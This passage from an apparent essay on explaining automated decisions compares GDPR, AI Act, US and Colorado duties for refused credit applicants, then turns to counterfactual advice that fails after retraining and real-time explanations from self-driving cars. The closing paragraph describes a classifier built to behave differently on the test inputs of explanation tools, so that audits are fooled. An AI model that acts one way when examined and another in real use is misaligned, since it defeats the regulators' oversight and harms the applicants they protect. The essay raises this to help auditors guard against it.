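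The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" is more demanding. If a lender's model checks the form for an "eligible" stamp, an explanation that leaves out the stamp wouldn't meet the requirement, no matter how well it predicted past decisions. A lender that used a language model to make decisions would also take a risk by passing on the model's explanation without checking it, since language models are often wrong about what would reverse their decisions.

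If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

The ruling interprets the current GDPR, which may change. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the law.

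### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide them.

The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to systems that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, except those used for critical infrastructure. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

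Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amendment that took effect in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many obligations for the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, but only those in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it.

It is less clear how many people can use the right yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender might argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

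The amended Act may also exempt many older systems. It applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would let a lender avoid Article 86 by keeping an old model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR right does. Because the GDPR right concerns automated decisions, Article 86 may be useful mainly for decisions that people make with the help of an AI system's output.

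BEUC argues that "meaningful" should mean the same in both laws, so that the standard from C-203/22 would apply to both. It has asked for official guidelines that adopt this reading and encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked. BEUC warns that the right could become a formality without such guidelines.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons. These reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

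The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in *CFPB to lenders* (2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not pick a reason from the CFPB's sample forms if it doesn't accurately and specifically explain the refusal.

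Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes Circular 2022-03, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) reports that Circular 2023-03 was also among them.

The CFPB withdrew the documents listed in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), mainly because its policy is now to avoid issuing guidance. It didn't dispute the content of any of them. America's Credit Unions, in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, quotes the CFPB's statement that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final" but that the Bureau should no longer enforce or rely on the documents.

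The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns this requirement.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 in May 2026, with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. This is unconfirmed, and it could be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn circular because the two are so similar in number and content.

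Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. If they refuse a loan or a new account, they will also have to show the customer all the data the AI system used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

### What the applicant would learn

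These duties require different kinds of information. The table shows replies that might satisfy each duty for the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4, although a court could demand more.

| Source of the duty | Possible reply | Shows where the decision changes? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the counterfactual that the Court suggested | "We compared your income of 5 with your debt of 4. An income of 7 or a debt of 2 would have led to approval." | Yes, at two points |
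| Article 86 of the AI Act | "Our model recommended refusal because your debt was high for your income, and a loan officer agreed." | No |
| US credit law | "Your debt is too high in relation to your income." | No |
| Colorado law | "Our AI system used an income of 5 and a debt of 4. Contact us if either figure is wrong." | No |

The Colorado reply can be useful even though it contains no reason, because an applicant can spot a wrong figure and ask the bank to correct it. But an applicant whose data are correct learns nothing from it about how to get a different decision.

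The US reply depends on what makes a reason "principal". SHAP makes income look much more important than debt in this refusal, so a lender that relied on it would probably write "insufficient income". That letter would steer the applicant away from paying off debt, even though paying it off would work just as well and may be easier. The letter would still be accurate in the sense that the lender did consider income.

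An accurate reason can also fail to reveal discrimination. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose a model refuses someone because of a short rental history. A letter giving this reason would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether using rental history disadvantages a particular racial group. Finding that out requires statistics on many applicants. Such statistics now carry less legal weight under Regulation B, because the July amendment removed the "effects test", which concerned practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.

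### Advice that stops working after retraining

An applicant may need months to earn more or pay off debt, and by then the lender may have retrained its model on newer data. Advice that was correct on the day of the refusal may then no longer lead to approval.

Suppose the lender's retrained model requires income to exceed debt by at least 4 instead of 3. This changes only seven of the 100 decisions in the grid. But every minimal counterfactual for the 72 applicants the old model refused led to a difference of exactly 3, so following that advice would no longer get any of them approved.

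Suppose instead that the retrained model approves applicants whose income is at least twice their debt. This changes nine decisions, and only some of the advice fails. The table shows what would happen if the applicant with income 5 and debt 4 followed different pieces of advice.

| Position after following the advice | Units of change | Original model | Difference of at least 4 | Income at least twice debt |
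|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 7, debt 4 | 2 | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| Income 6, debt 3 | 2 | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| Income 5, debt 2 | 2 | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| Income 8, debt 4 | 3 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Income 5, debt 1 | 3 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

An extra unit of change protects the applicant against both new models, but it makes the total change they have to make 50% larger. Describing the boundary precisely therefore conflicts with giving advice that lasts. Counterfactuals that greatly overshoot the boundary, like those OpenAI's o3 gave when it wasn't asked for a small change, describe it poorly but would survive most small shifts in it.

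The share of advice that fails in these examples depends entirely on the new rules chosen, so it doesn't indicate how often real advice fails. A lender could estimate that rate for its own model by applying past advice to each retrained version and counting the refusals. It could also retrain the model on different samples of its data before advising anyone, and recommend only changes that would lead every version to approve the applicant. This wouldn't protect applicants from a deliberate change in policy, but the lender could do that by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

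Advice that fails under a new model may still have explained the old one faithfully. The Court of Justice also referred to data that *would have led* to a different result, which concerns the decision already made. But an applicant who reads "an income of 7 would have led to approval" may easily take it as a promise about the next application.

### Explaining a car's decisions as it drives

A self-driving car makes decisions too quickly for anyone to ask for an explanation of each one. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, September 2026) reports that researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, built a system that lets cars explain their decisions in real time.

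An explanation given in real time may or may not affect the decision it describes. A self-driving car could first describe the scene, such as "a pedestrian is about to cross", and then choose its action based on that description. Or one network could drive while another described what it was doing. A passenger might hear the same sentence at the same moment in both cases, but a mistake in the description would affect the driving only in the first.

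Engineers could distinguish these designs by editing the description while leaving the camera images unchanged. If they deleted the pedestrian from the description and the car still braked, the braking didn't depend on that part. They could also replay the drive in a simulator without the pedestrian to test whether the explanation named something that affected the decision.

Even an explanation that passed both tests might leave the boundary unclear. A passenger who heard "I braked because a pedestrian was about to cross" wouldn't know how close the pedestrian had to be. Engineers could find out by moving a simulated pedestrian further away until the car no longer braked.

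### What outsiders can check

Applicants and passengers usually can't experiment on the system that made the decision. A collection of refusal letters can show whether lenders give specific reasons or send everyone the same sentence, but the letters alone rarely show whether the reasons given are the ones that led to the decision.

Outsiders can sometimes disprove a reason if they also know other applicants' data and results. Suppose the lender writes that it refuses everyone with an income below 7. One approved applicant with income 5 and debt 2 would show that this is false. A vague reason such as "income too low" is much harder to disprove, which gives lenders a motive to be vague.

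Data on refused applicants alone would be less useful. Colorado's law will give refused customers the data behind their refusals, and they could pool it. But only an approval could disprove the claim that the lender refuses everyone with an income below 7. Refusals can, however, disprove a claim about approvals. If the lender says it approves everyone with income of at least 7 and debt of at most 5, one refused applicant with income 7 and debt 5 is a counterexample.

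Under the ruling in C-203/22, a court or data protection authority can examine information that a company considers a trade secret. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can order operators it supervises to provide access to their systems. The Office mainly supervises systems whose developers also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would therefore usually remain responsible for an ordinary credit model.

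An authority with access could submit altered applications, measure the precision of a stated reason, and check whether following the lender's advice reverses the refusal. It would need to query the system that makes the real decisions and compare the answers with the lender's records. Otherwise, a dishonest lender could make its model behave differently on test applications, as Slack and colleagues' classifier did on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.
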